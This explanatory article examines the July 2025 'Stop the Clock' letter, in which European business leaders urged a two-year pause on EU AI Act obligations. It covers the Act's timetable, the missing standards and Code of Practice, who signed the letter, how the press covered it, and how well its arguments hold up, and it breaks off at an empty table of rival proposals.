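# The July 2025 "Stop the Clock" letter from European business leaders on the EU AI Act

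## What did the letter ask for, and what did the law require at the time?

On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published an open letter asking the European Commission for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the main obligations still to come under the EU AI Act. The letter was addressed to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Executive Vice-Presidents Henna Virkkunen (technology) and Stéphane Séjourné (industrial strategy), and Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplifying EU law. The heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and several dozen other organisations signed it. The Commission rejected the request the next day.

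The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can be used for many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT.

### The timetable on 3 July 2025

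The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). However, each group of provisions binds companies only from its own application date. Article 113 sets these dates, and its original wording is on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page. The general application date is 2 August 2026, and all other dates are exceptions to it.

| Application date | What starts to apply | Position on 3 July 2025 |
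|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited uses, definitions, duty to ensure staff understand AI ("AI literacy") | Already applying |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, governance rules, most penalties | 30 days away |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 13 months away |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law (Annex I), such as medical devices | 25 months away |

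The Commission could not start enforcing the rules for GPAI models until a year after they took effect. Article 113 brought most of the penalties chapter into application in August 2025 but left out Article 101, which covers fines on GPAI providers. *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*, from the technology-law society SCL, explains that a provider releasing a new model after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, while the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, would begin on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market had until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's digital spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, gave the same years to Kroet (2025) in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. A company that ignored the GPAI rules in the autumn of 2025 would therefore have been breaking the law with no prospect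 of a Commission fine for most of a year, an interval the signatories did not mention.

### The missing standards and the missing Code

The signatories did mention that companies lacked the documents meant to help them comply. For high-risk systems, these are mainly harmonised standards, which turn the legal requirements into technical specifications that engineers can build to and check. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards in June 2021, with experts from industry, academia and wider society. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the law presumes that a system following it meets the matching requirements. This "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof towards the public authorities. Without a standard, a company has to make its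 own case that it complies, and cannot be sure a regulator will accept it.

In July 2025 the standards were far from finished. At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), a journalist said they were expected to be finished in the summer of 2026, when the Annex III rules were to start applying. Regnier would not give a date, saying the standards "will be ready when they will be ready". They were still behind three months later. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that their technical boards, meeting on 14–16 October, had adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work.

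GPAI providers were waiting for the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that a provider can sign to show how it meets its duties. Commission-appointed experts had been drafting it since September 2024, with more than 1,000 stakeholders taking part. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees GPAI models, was supposed to publish it in early May 2025, as Pinsent Masons noted in *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). It was still unpublished on 3 July. The experts submitted it on 10 July, and the Commission's guidelines on the GPAI obligations followed on 18 July, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That left providers 23 days with the Code and 15 with the guidelines before the duties began. The Commission and the member states also had to assess the Code's adequacy before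 it counted as a recognised way of showing compliance.

### The text of the letter

The letter opens by praising Europe's long-standing, careful balance between regulation and innovation, which the signatories said people around the world see as a cornerstone of the "European model". They compared AI to steam power and the Internet, and expected it to remake whole sectors, from energy and manufacturing to life sciences and defence. They wrote that Europe's ability to lead would decide whether it could meet the challenges that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, described in his 2024 report on EU competitiveness.

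The letter then complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" were disrupting the balance, endangering both the growth of European AI companies and the ability of every other industry to deploy AI at the scale that global competition requires. This complaint was about EU regulation generally, and the letter first named the AI Act about halfway through, in the paragraph that makes the request. The signatories listed "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages, alongside its industrial base and research, and did not present themselves as opponents of regulation. They also welcomed the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan and its promise to simplify the rules.

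They wanted that promise to go further. The Commission was preparing a "digital omnibus", a single proposal amending several digital laws, and a "digital fitness check", a review of the EU's digital rules as a whole. They wrote that both should mark a decisive turn towards more proportionate regulation, and that the benefits should reach large established companies as well as start-ups and small firms.

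The request itself takes up two sentences. The signatories welcomed "recent discussions" about postponing enforcement while guidelines and standards were still in development. To end the resulting uncertainty they urged the Commission to propose a two-year clock-stop "before key obligations enter into force", and gave two purposes for it: "reasonable implementation by companies", and "further simplification of the new rules". The pause was to cover obligations "on e.g. high-risk AI systems", due in August 2026, and those for GPAI models, due in August 2025 with the Code still missing. (Strictly, the GPAI obligations were about to *apply*. They had been in force for eleven months.)

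In the rest of the letter, the signatories argue that a delay would show investors that Europe is serious about competitiveness and create room to find "pragmatic avenues for regulatory simplification" for GPAI models, high-risk systems and digital regulation more broadly. They say they have developed "detailed proposals" and are ready to work on them with the Commission, but the letter does not describe any. They close by accepting that AI must be regulated, provided that the regulation is "simplified and practical".

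If the pause is only meant to give companies time to comply, it can end once the standards and the Code exist and firms have had a reasonable period to work with them. The law would then apply as adopted in 2024. If the pause is also meant for simplification, legislators are meant to use it to rewrite the obligations, and companies may never have to meet the original ones. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, called the letter "remarkable" and stressed that its signatories did not question the need for a sound legal framework and only wanted legal certainty. This fairly describes the first purpose but underplays the second, because a business that wanted only certainty would have little reason to ask for the rules themselves to change.

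The letter gives no new dates. A two-year delay would move the GPAI duties to 2 August 2027 and those for Annex III systems to 2 August 2028. The signatories did not mention the separate 2027 date for AI inside regulated products, and their use of "e.g." leaves unclear whether that date should move too. They asked for a fixed two-year pause, with no provision for shortening it if the standards arrived early.

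### Why the Commission could not grant it alone

The application dates are part of the Act, which the European Parliament and the Council (the body of national ministers) adopted together under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission alone can propose EU legislation, but it cannot suspend a law that the other two institutions have passed. A few months earlier, in a proposal to delay some sustainability rules (EU Monitor, *COM(2025)80*, 2025), the Commission had said that the only way to delay application dates was to propose changing them. The signatories therefore urged the Commission to "propose" a clock-stop.

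For GPAI models, this was close to impossible in the time left. The sustainability delay had gone through unusually fast, taking 47 days from proposal to final adoption. At the same speed, a proposal made on the day of the letter would have become law on 19 August, more than two weeks after the GPAI duties began. No proposal was ready, and Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, had already conceded in an interview with Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*, that the Commission's legislative proposal was not expected before the last quarter of the year.

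Standerski's stopgap was an informal understanding that the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the GPAI rules on time. Regulators have been similarly lenient before. In *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, reminded Andrews that data protection authorities gave companies time to adjust after the two "Schrems" judgments upset the legal basis for sending personal data abroad. But such leniency does not postpone the legal duty, which is what the signatories had asked for.

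### Where "stop the clock" came from

The phrase "stop the clock" came from a delay to EU sustainability laws earlier in 2025. On 26 February the Commission proposed postponing parts of two laws, one requiring companies to report on sustainability and the other requiring them to check their supply chains for environmental and human rights harms. Parliament and Council adopted the postponement on 14 April as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025). Listed small and medium-sized companies, and large companies that had not yet begun reporting, got two more years. The first group of companies covered by the supply-chain law got one more year. The directive passed quickly because governments and MEPs agreed not to change the Commission's text, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council adopts 'Stop the clock' directive* (2025).

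According to the directive's recitals, which set out its reasons, legislators delayed the reporting requirements because the Commission was working on simplifying the rules, and they wanted to spare companies the cost of preparing for requirements that might soon change. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that in February 2026 the Council signed off on a revision under which only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover have to report. The delay that gave the mechanism its name was therefore the first step towards a much narrower law, and anyone reading the AI letter with that precedent in mind had grounds to take its second purpose seriously.

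### Who had asked before

By July 2025 the idea of doing the same for AI had been public for about two months. PYMNTS traced it to a May report by the regulatory news service MLex that the Commission was considering such a step. On 2 June Poland, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). The paper listed a suggestion from stakeholders to reuse the sustainability mechanism for technology laws, including the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, where "compliance tools like standards are not available". The July letter does not have that condition.

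Digital ministers discussed the paper in Luxembourg on 6 June. Czechia wanted a two-year delay. Andrews reported that the Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalírek, wanted it to cover every part of the AI Act that did not yet apply, but according to heise's *AI Regulation*, he asked to delay only some of those parts. Germany's Karsten Wildberger was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late. Denmark's Caroline Stage Olsen went beyond the AI Act and called for a moratorium on new digital rules. Spain's Oscar López was wary. He supported simplification but not deregulation, and said the task was "synchronizing our clocks" rather than stopping them.

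Virkkunen said the EU "should not rule out" a partial delay to the AI Act if the supporting documents came too late for companies to use, but she also complained that the debate itself was creating uncertainty and making companies less willing to engage with the rules. *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025), by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, quotes her denying any plan to "change the main structure of our legislation" at a press conference around the same time. Even Poland was more cautious than its paper's slogan suggested. Standerski told Bertuzzi on 11 June that any delay should depend on whether the compliance tools were ready, and acknowledged the fear that industry would slow its own work on the standards if given more time.

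More calls for a pause came in late June. Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told his parliament that the AI Act was an example of "confusing" EU regulation because it was arriving without common standards, Biometric Update reported in *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise a pause with other EU leaders that week, making him the first head of government to call for one, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). The next day, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) urged leaders to stop the clock for as long as the necessary standards were missing. CCIA Europe is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. On 1 July, a group of tech executives, founders and investors published "Europe Must Hit Pause on the AI Act", which is separate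 from the "Stop the Clock" letter published two days later.

Virkkunen gave an interview to Politico that same week. According to Pinsent Masons, she said the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, based on whether the standards were final. A journalist at the 4 July briefing said she had also wanted companies to have one year to comply once the standards were done. The business leaders, by contrast, asked for a fixed two-year delay that would also cover GPAI models.

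## Who organised and signed the letter, and how did the press report it?

The coalition behind the request, the EU AI Champions Initiative, was less than five months old. Eunews' *EU AI Champions* (2025) reported that more than 60 European companies, from start-ups to long-established firms, announced it on 10 February 2025. They presented it at the AI Action Summit in Paris, hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. General Catalyst's *Launching the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’ to Unlock Europe’s Full Potential* (2025) describes a meeting directly after the launch between the companies, several heads of government and von der Leyen, to whom they wrote in July.

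When the Initiative launched, more than 20 investors had committed €150 billion to AI opportunities in Europe over five years, according to HLTH's *General Catalyst Launches EU AI Champions Initiative* (2025). This money was not a budget for the Initiative itself.

The launch statement already called for Europe to "simplify regulations and remove barriers to AI scaling" and to harmonise its technology laws, alongside proposals on data sharing, infrastructure and education. It did not mention the AI Act or a pause. *An ambitious agenda for European AI* (2025), a long report that General Catalyst published with the launch, mixes complaints about European rules with praise for them, as the July letter does. It lists a "bias towards regulation", though with "sound intentions", among the habits that made Europe defensive about technology. A few pages later, it describes the trust that regulation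 creates as a possible advantage in finance, healthcare and energy.

The EU AI Champions Initiative later said it had the support of more than 110 organisations, with a combined stock-market value of over $3 trillion and 3.7 million jobs in Europe. Organisations apply through an online form, and the organisers decide which ones to list. Supporting the Initiative did not commit an organisation to the letter, which had fewer than half as many signatories in July 2025.

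### General Catalyst's role

General Catalyst is a US venture capital firm that opened its first London office in 2021. It had about 90 European companies in its portfolio when its leaders told Sifted, a news site covering start-ups, that they planned to invest $1 billion a year in Europe. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who runs its European business, co-founded La Famiglia, a Berlin venture capital firm that merged with General Catalyst. She signed the Initiative's launch statement, wrote the foreword to the report and signed the July letter on behalf of "EU AI Champions". General Catalyst's name does not appear in the letter, although the Initiative's website states that the firm leads the Initiative.

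General Catalyst's profile *Jeannette zu Fürstenberg* mentions "various lobbying efforts" for entrepreneurship in Europe and a contribution to the debate on the AI Act. It also names her as a member of Mistral's board and lists Mistral and Personio, a maker of human-resources software, among her early investments. Both companies signed the letter.

At least six other signatories have also had money from General Catalyst or La Famiglia:

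- **Pelico**, which makes supply-chain software for factories. General Catalyst led its $40 million funding round in June 2025, the month before the letter, and had been an early backer with La Famiglia, according to General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Pelico* (2025).
- **Parloa**, which makes AI agents for customer service. General Catalyst's *Doubling Down on Parloa* (2026) records that the firm co-led one round and then led the next, worth $350 million.
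- **Autone**, which makes stock-management software for retailers. The investment is the subject of General Catalyst's *Our Investment in autone*.
- **Langdock**, which sells a chatbot platform to businesses. General Catalyst and La Famiglia led its $3 million seed round, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Langdock reels in $3M for its LLM-agnostic enterprise chatbot* (2024).
- **Black Forest Labs**, which develops image-generating models. The company named General Catalyst among its existing investors in Black Forest Labs' *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025).
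- **EthonAI**, which analyses manufacturing data. General Catalyst was already an investor when the company raised a further $16.5 million, according to Index Ventures' *EthonAI raises $16.5m Series A*.

The largest of these relationships is with Mistral, France's leading AI developer. General Catalyst backed Mistral from the start and co-led its €600 million funding round in June 2024 (General Catalyst, *Tripling Down on Mistral AI*, 2024).

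Most of the signatories have no such link on record, and some companies close to General Catalyst did not sign. Zu Fürstenberg also sits on the board of Helsing, a German defence company that did not sign. The February launch statement had presented three partnerships as models for Europe: Novo Nordisk with Cradle, Helsing with Loft Orbital, and SAP with Mistral. Only the younger or smaller AI partner in each pair (Cradle, Loft Orbital and Mistral) signed the letter.

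The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that seek to influence EU policy. The Initiative's home page gives no registration number, but the Initiative or General Catalyst may still be registered. Germany has its own register for those who lobby its federal parliament and government. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags La Famiglia GmbH* (2026) shows that General Catalyst's Berlin entity first registered there on 14 November 2025, four months after the letter. The entity reported spending between €170,001 and €180,000 on lobbying in 2025 and included EU legislation among its areas of interest. The entry lists one specific project, a proposed European defence technology programme, and does not mention the AI Act.

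### The signatories

*Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act*, a July 2025 article in the trade publication RCR Wireless, listed 50 signatories. By July 2026 the Initiative's own site listed 58. The table groups the signatories by kind, which takes some judgement for companies such as Flix or Celonis, and marks the eight additions with a dagger.

| Kind | Signatories |
|---|---|
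| Large and established companies | Adyen, Airbus, Artemis, ASML, Axa, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, CM.com†, Dassault Systèmes, Flix, Loh Group, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, OLX, Philips, Prosus, Publicis, Ravensburger, Siemens Energy, Südzucker, Supercell, TNG†, TomTom, TotalEnergies, United Internet |
| Developers of generative AI models | Black Forest Labs, ElevenLabs, Mistral |
| Other start-ups and younger companies | Alan, Autone†, Bitpanda, Brainly, Cambrium, Celonis, Circus†, Cradle, EthonAI, Freepik†, Kayrros, Langdock, Loft Orbital, Mirakl, Owkin, Parloa, Pelico, Personio, Photoroom†, Picnic, Pigment, Sana Labs, Skeleton Technologies, Spread AI |
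| Associations and coalitions | ASD (aerospace and defence)†, Dutch Startup Association†, EU AI Champions, European AI Forum, German AI Association, German Startup Association |

The best-known signatories run large companies: Guillaume Faury of Airbus, Christophe Fouquet of ASML, Ola Källenius of Mercedes-Benz, Jean-Laurent Bonnafé of BNP Paribas, Thomas Buberl of Axa and Patrick Pouyanné of TotalEnergies. Arthur Mensch signed for Mistral, Robin Rombach for Black Forest Labs and Mati Staniszewski for ElevenLabs. Fouquet had spoken in support of the Initiative's launch in February.

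Not all the signatories were chief executives, though much of the press described them that way. Grazia Vittadini, who signed for Lufthansa, was the airline's technology chief. Others, such as Verena Pausder of the German Startup Association and Jan Pie of ASD, headed associations. It is hard to tell how much support an association's signature represents, because its head speaks for many member companies that did not sign individually.

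Most of the organisations are French, German or Dutch. None of the big national telecoms operators signed, but Ralph Dommermuth signed for United Internet, the parent company of the German mobile operator 1&1. RCR Wireless reported, not quite accurately, that no telecoms operator had signed.

Few of the signatories develop the kind of general-purpose model that the August 2025 duties covered. Mistral is the clearest example of one that does. Many more use AI in their business or build it into their products. Philips makes medical devices and Personio sells software for managing staff, so the half of the request about the high-risk rules matters more directly to them.

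### What the press stressed

The Financial Times published one of the first and most widely repeated accounts. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) relayed it and described the letter alongside pressure from the US government, large technology companies and European business groups. It also mentioned a letter earlier that week from the heads of more than 30 start-ups, apparently the separate appeal of 1 July, which called the law a "rushed ticking time bomb". Patrick Van Eecke, a partner at the law firm Cooley, complained that the rules ignored "the most important thing for industry, which is certainty". Cooley listed the article in *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025).

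The news agency AFP also dwelt on American pressure, recalling in *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) that US Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive" European regulation in February. The story ends by disclosing that AFP has a deal allowing Mistral's chatbot to draw on its articles. Judging by the extract in OODA Loop's *ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay Start of AI Act Rules*, Bloomberg focused on the rules for the most powerful models and on the Commission's failure to deliver guidance on time.

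Kroet, writing for Euronews, linked the letter to the dispute over the Code of Practice and noted that Google and other companies had been asking for a grace period to comply with it. In Germany, heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* presented the letter as widening a lobbying campaign that had until then come mainly from large US technology companies. The outlet also noted that more than 150 managers of European companies had earlier asked legislators to reconsider the AI Act before adopting it.

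On the day of the letter, Reuters published *Explainer-Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (Mukherjee, 2025), which set out the GPAI duties and companies' worries about compliance costs. A Commission spokesperson had said that officials were discussing when to *implement* the Code, with the end of 2025 as one option. Mukherjee mistook this for a plan to *publish* it by the end of the year, six months or more behind schedule. The experts submitted the finished Code a week after the article appeared.

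### Why the numbers differ

Press reports gave at least four different totals for the signatories within two days. Verdict repeated the Financial Times' figure of 44 companies, while Silicon Canals and Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reported more than 45 signatories or business leaders. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* put the number at nearly 50.

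| Account | Number | Whom it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kroet (Euronews) | More than 40 | Companies |
| Financial Times, via SiliconANGLE | 44 | Companies |
| Mukherjee (Reuters) | 45 | Companies |
| Bloomberg, via OODA Loop | More than 45 | Organisations |
| AFP | 46 | Top executives |
| heise | 46 | Heads of companies, forums and associations |
| Agence Europe | Nearly 50 | Chief executives |
| RCR Wireless | 50 | All signatories, listed by employer |

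Some of the variation may come from what each outlet counted. Four of the 50 entries are not companies: EU AI Champions, the European AI Forum and the two German associations. Without them, 46 remain, which matches AFP's number. This is only an inference, and heise's description counts against it because heise's 46 already include forums and associations.

Alternatively, the list may still have been growing, so that journalists who saw it early counted 44 names and later ones counted 46 and then 50. The organisers did add eight names afterwards, but none of the accounts explains its figure. Several outlets used "more than 45", so it was probably the Initiative's own phrase, and Reuters' 45 may be a shortened version.

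### Errors in the coverage

Kroet mistakenly named Siemens as a signatory. Christian Bruch signed the letter as chief executive of Siemens Energy, a separate listed company. The mistake is understandable because Siemens had backed the Initiative at its launch, but its chief executive, Roland Busch, did not want to sign a letter that only sought a delay. Bloomberg and heise both correctly named Siemens Energy.

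Alphabet and Meta are not on the list either. Press reports linked them to the letter in stages. In the 3 July explainer, Mukherjee wrote that "groups representing" big US technology companies had called for a delay, as had European companies such as Mistral and ASML. The next day, Reuters' *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* (2025) dropped the reference to groups and named Alphabet and Meta alongside Mistral and ASML. Reuters did not claim that the US companies had signed the letter, but the distinction was now easy to miss. TechCrunch's summary of the Reuters story, *EU says it will continue rolling out AI legislation on schedule* (Iyer, 2025), described a "concerted effort by over a hundred tech companies". The letter had about 50 signatories, and many of them, such as Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker, are not technology companies. IAPP, the privacy professionals'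 association, reported CCIA Europe's lobbying separately from the letter.

Several outlets were also wrong about the state of the law. RCR Wireless wrote that the Act was due to come into force from 2 August 2025, but it had done so a year earlier. Verdict expected it to be "enforced" that August, but the Commission would not have powers to enforce the GPAI rules for another year. AFP and Euronews correctly reported that the Act had entered into force in 2024. The errors made the request look smaller than it was, because the signatories were asking to pause a law that companies already had to follow in part.

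Some reports also made the letter's argument more pointed. SiliconANGLE wrote that the companies warned the Act could stop Europe from keeping pace with China and the United States, but the letter mentions neither country.

IAPP quoted the sentence "this is not a call for delay for delay's sake" as part of the letter, but it is not in the text on the Initiative's site and probably comes from a statement issued with the letter. Silicon Canals' summary of the Initiative's position uses similar language, but goes further than the letter by describing a delay until practical standards and guidance were in place and by including the high-risk obligations due in August 2027. If those obligations were included, a two-year pause would have pushed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices back to August 2029.

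## How well did the letter's arguments hold up?

The signatories argued that companies lacked the tools to comply, that the rules were unclear and overlapping, that European competitiveness was at risk, and that a pause would relieve the uncertainty. The first argument is the easiest to check because it depends mostly on dates.

### Missing standards and a late Code

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies had been aiming for August 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* (2025). The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, shows that in the second quarter of 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the first high-risk rules were to apply,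 and that by September 2025 the standards committee expected to deliver its first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

The signatories were right about the high-risk rules. CEN-CENELEC announced the first finished standard on 30 July 2026, three days before the rules were originally due to apply (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standard covers quality management, one of ten areas in which the European Commission had asked for standards. It gives companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and listed it.

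The Commission argued that companies could comply without harmonised standards. Regnier told Kroet in April 2025 that standards "are not mandatory", although they would make compliance much easier, and that the Commission might offer temporary alternatives. This is legally correct, but going without standards can be expensive. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, points to the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Some of those rules had no harmonised standards until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside body to certify products they could otherwise have assessed themselves. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the same problem would arise for biometric systems, whose providers may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards. Providers of the other Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, may assess themselves with or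 without standards. Without them, these providers would be less sure they had done enough, but they would not need an outside check.

Some opponents of a delay blamed industry for the missing standards. On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individual experts sent the Commission a letter from the digital rights network EDRi, *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories wrote that industry was "mainly responsible" for the delay and should not profit from it. Companies have a large presence in the drafting, but that does not show that they slowed it down. The committee's own presentation gives other causes: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting. Smith adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established technical practice to write down. Outsiders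 have had trouble judging the matter. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (November 2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness about how the standards are made.

Keeping the deadline also had drawbacks. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to speed up the work. They gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, and decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, leaving any remaining comments for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

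The argument is much weaker for GPAI models. The missing standards concern only high-risk systems, and the Code of Practice, due by 2 May 2025, came out on 10 July, a week after the letter. A two-year pause was a large remedy for that delay. Providers had little time left before August, but fines were still a year away, and King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025) advised companies that signatories effectively had until August 2026 to bring new models fully into line with the Code.

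Mistral and Black Forest Labs, two of the three generative-model developers that signed the letter, then signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists both as signatories. It does not list the third, ElevenLabs, which specialises in synthetic speech and may not count as a GPAI provider. Mistral may still have wanted a delay, since once the Commission had refused one, the Code was the simplest way to show compliance with duties that were coming anyway. But the duties are hard to call unworkable when the European company most affected by them accepted them so readily. Meta had not signed the letter, but Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, cited it in a post on 18 July announcing that Meta would not sign the Code. The legal news site Mondaq quoted the post.

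### Unclear and overlapping rules

The signatories gave no example of an overlap, but medical devices provide one. Some software reads brain scans and alerts doctors to a possible stroke. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, diagnostic software like this generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Article 6 of the AI Act classifies an AI product as high-risk if it needs this kind of outside approval under one of the product laws in Annex I. The manufacturer therefore has to comply with both laws.

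Both laws require the company to manage risks, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act has more specific requirements for training data, automatic logging and human oversight, and it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health.

Legislators foresaw much of this duplication. Article 8 lets the manufacturer include the AI Act's tests and paperwork in what it already produces for the device rules. Under Article 43, the notified body checks both sets of requirements in a single procedure. This requires notified bodies qualified to check the AI requirements, and in the spring of 2026 these bodies were still waiting for formal designation.

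Signatories who gave details complained more about specific provisions than about the law as a whole. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, which makes e-commerce software, told Sifted that his company was "comfortable with 90% of the AI Act". One of his objections concerned the distinction between a system's provider, who has most of the duties, and its deployer, who uses it. A deployer can become a provider by making a "substantial modification", a term Weber said nobody could define. Article 3 does define it, as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Still, a company that retrains a system on its own data may struggle to tell whether it has made such a change. Weber also complained that regulators in the 27 member states interpreted the Act differently.

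Guidance could solve some of these problems and an amendment could solve others, but a delay alone would solve none of them. The timing is also awkward for the signatories because the clearest overlaps are in products such as those made by Philips, which signed the letter, and the rules for these products were not due until August 2027. The letter does not mention that date.

There is also no agreement on how to remove the overlap. One proposal was to move products to a different part of Annex I, so that the AI Act's requirements would apply to them only through the law for their own sector. *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), a German open letter of 11 March, opposed this on the grounds that it would fragment the rules, create new legal uncertainty and cost companies more in the long run.

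### Competitiveness

The letter contains no figures to support its warning about competitiveness. In 2021, the Commission published estimates of what it would cost to comply with its original proposal. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it expected the provider to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's value. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, but this is a second-hand figure.

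Both figures are forecasts. Nobody has been able to measure the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, which did not yet apply in July 2025 and still do not because they were postponed. Sums of this size are trivial for Airbus or BNP Paribas but matter more to a start-up with one product and little revenue. Julia Elf, who co-founded the health start-up Elfcare and supported the separate start-up letter, told Sifted that bigger companies "will probably be fine", while smaller ones may move away or lose investors. The cost argument is therefore weakest for the large companies that gave the July letter most of its prominence.

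Europe's other handicaps have been measured better than the AI Act's effect on investment. Draghi's 2024 report, which the signatories cited, found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The EU accounted for about 5% of the venture capital raised worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States. The report also lists regulation as a handicap, citing a survey in which more than 60% of EU companies called it an obstacle to investment. The survey measured opinions of regulation in general, so it provides little evidence of how much investment the AI Act has deterred.

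Computing power is harder to judge. Euronews (2026) reported that each of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would need at least 100,000 chips, most of which come from the United States. Yet Christian Klein, head of the software company SAP, said he had not seen a shortage of data centres hold up any customer's AI project, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*. Both may be right, since SAP's customers mostly want to use AI in their businesses, which takes far less computing power than training a large model.

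The case against regulation rests largely on statements by executives and industry groups. BDI (2025), the main German industry federation, presented a long list of digital laws alongside the EU's lag behind the United States and China, but this does not show that the laws caused the lag. Busch of Siemens called the AI Act a key reason Europe was behind (Revill, 2025, *Siemens and SAP call for EU to revise its AI regulations*). In April 2026, he said that most of Siemens's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden (The Star, 2026, *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*). That claim concerns a specific decision, but Busch was campaigning to change the rules, and the large American market could also explain the investment.

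Europe was behind in AI before most of the Act applied, so the cost of complying cannot explain the gap. Fear of future rules may have put off some investors, but the signatories offered no evidence of that.

### Would a pause create certainty?

In June 2025, Virkkunen complained that merely discussing a delay made companies less willing to apply the rules, heise reported. Her complaint gives a reason for doubt. A company that expects a deadline to move has little incentive to hire compliance staff or start testing its products, and one that prepares on time may have spent money on requirements that later change.

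Talk of a pause could also tempt governments to delay. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, called such talk a "vicious circle" in its report on a round table it held in September 2025 with regulators, NGOs and several member states, according to Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Member states could put off appointing their national authorities, which would leave companies with nobody to consult and strengthen the case for another delay. These appointments were due by 2 August 2025. According to *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter organised by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance on behalf of smaller technology firms, only eight of the 27 member states had designated the authorities responsible for checking products on the market. That fits the concern but does not confirm it, since governments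 often miss such deadlines without any talk of a pause.

On the other hand, a fixed date does little for a company that cannot tell how to comply. Denmark's Stage Olsen made this case to Stieffatre in October 2025. If companies could not comply because standards and guidelines were missing, she asked, "what's the point?" She blamed the authorities, saying "It's our fault if we're not ready".

The letter's second purpose, simplification, weakens the claim further, because companies would not have known their 2028 obligations until that work was finished. The rules could also be delayed without being improved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) judged that this had happened with the amendment adopted in 2026, calling its changes "more cosmetic than real".

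### Rival proposals

Other groups wanted more than the signatories, or less, or nothing at all.

| Who | What to pause | Until when | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
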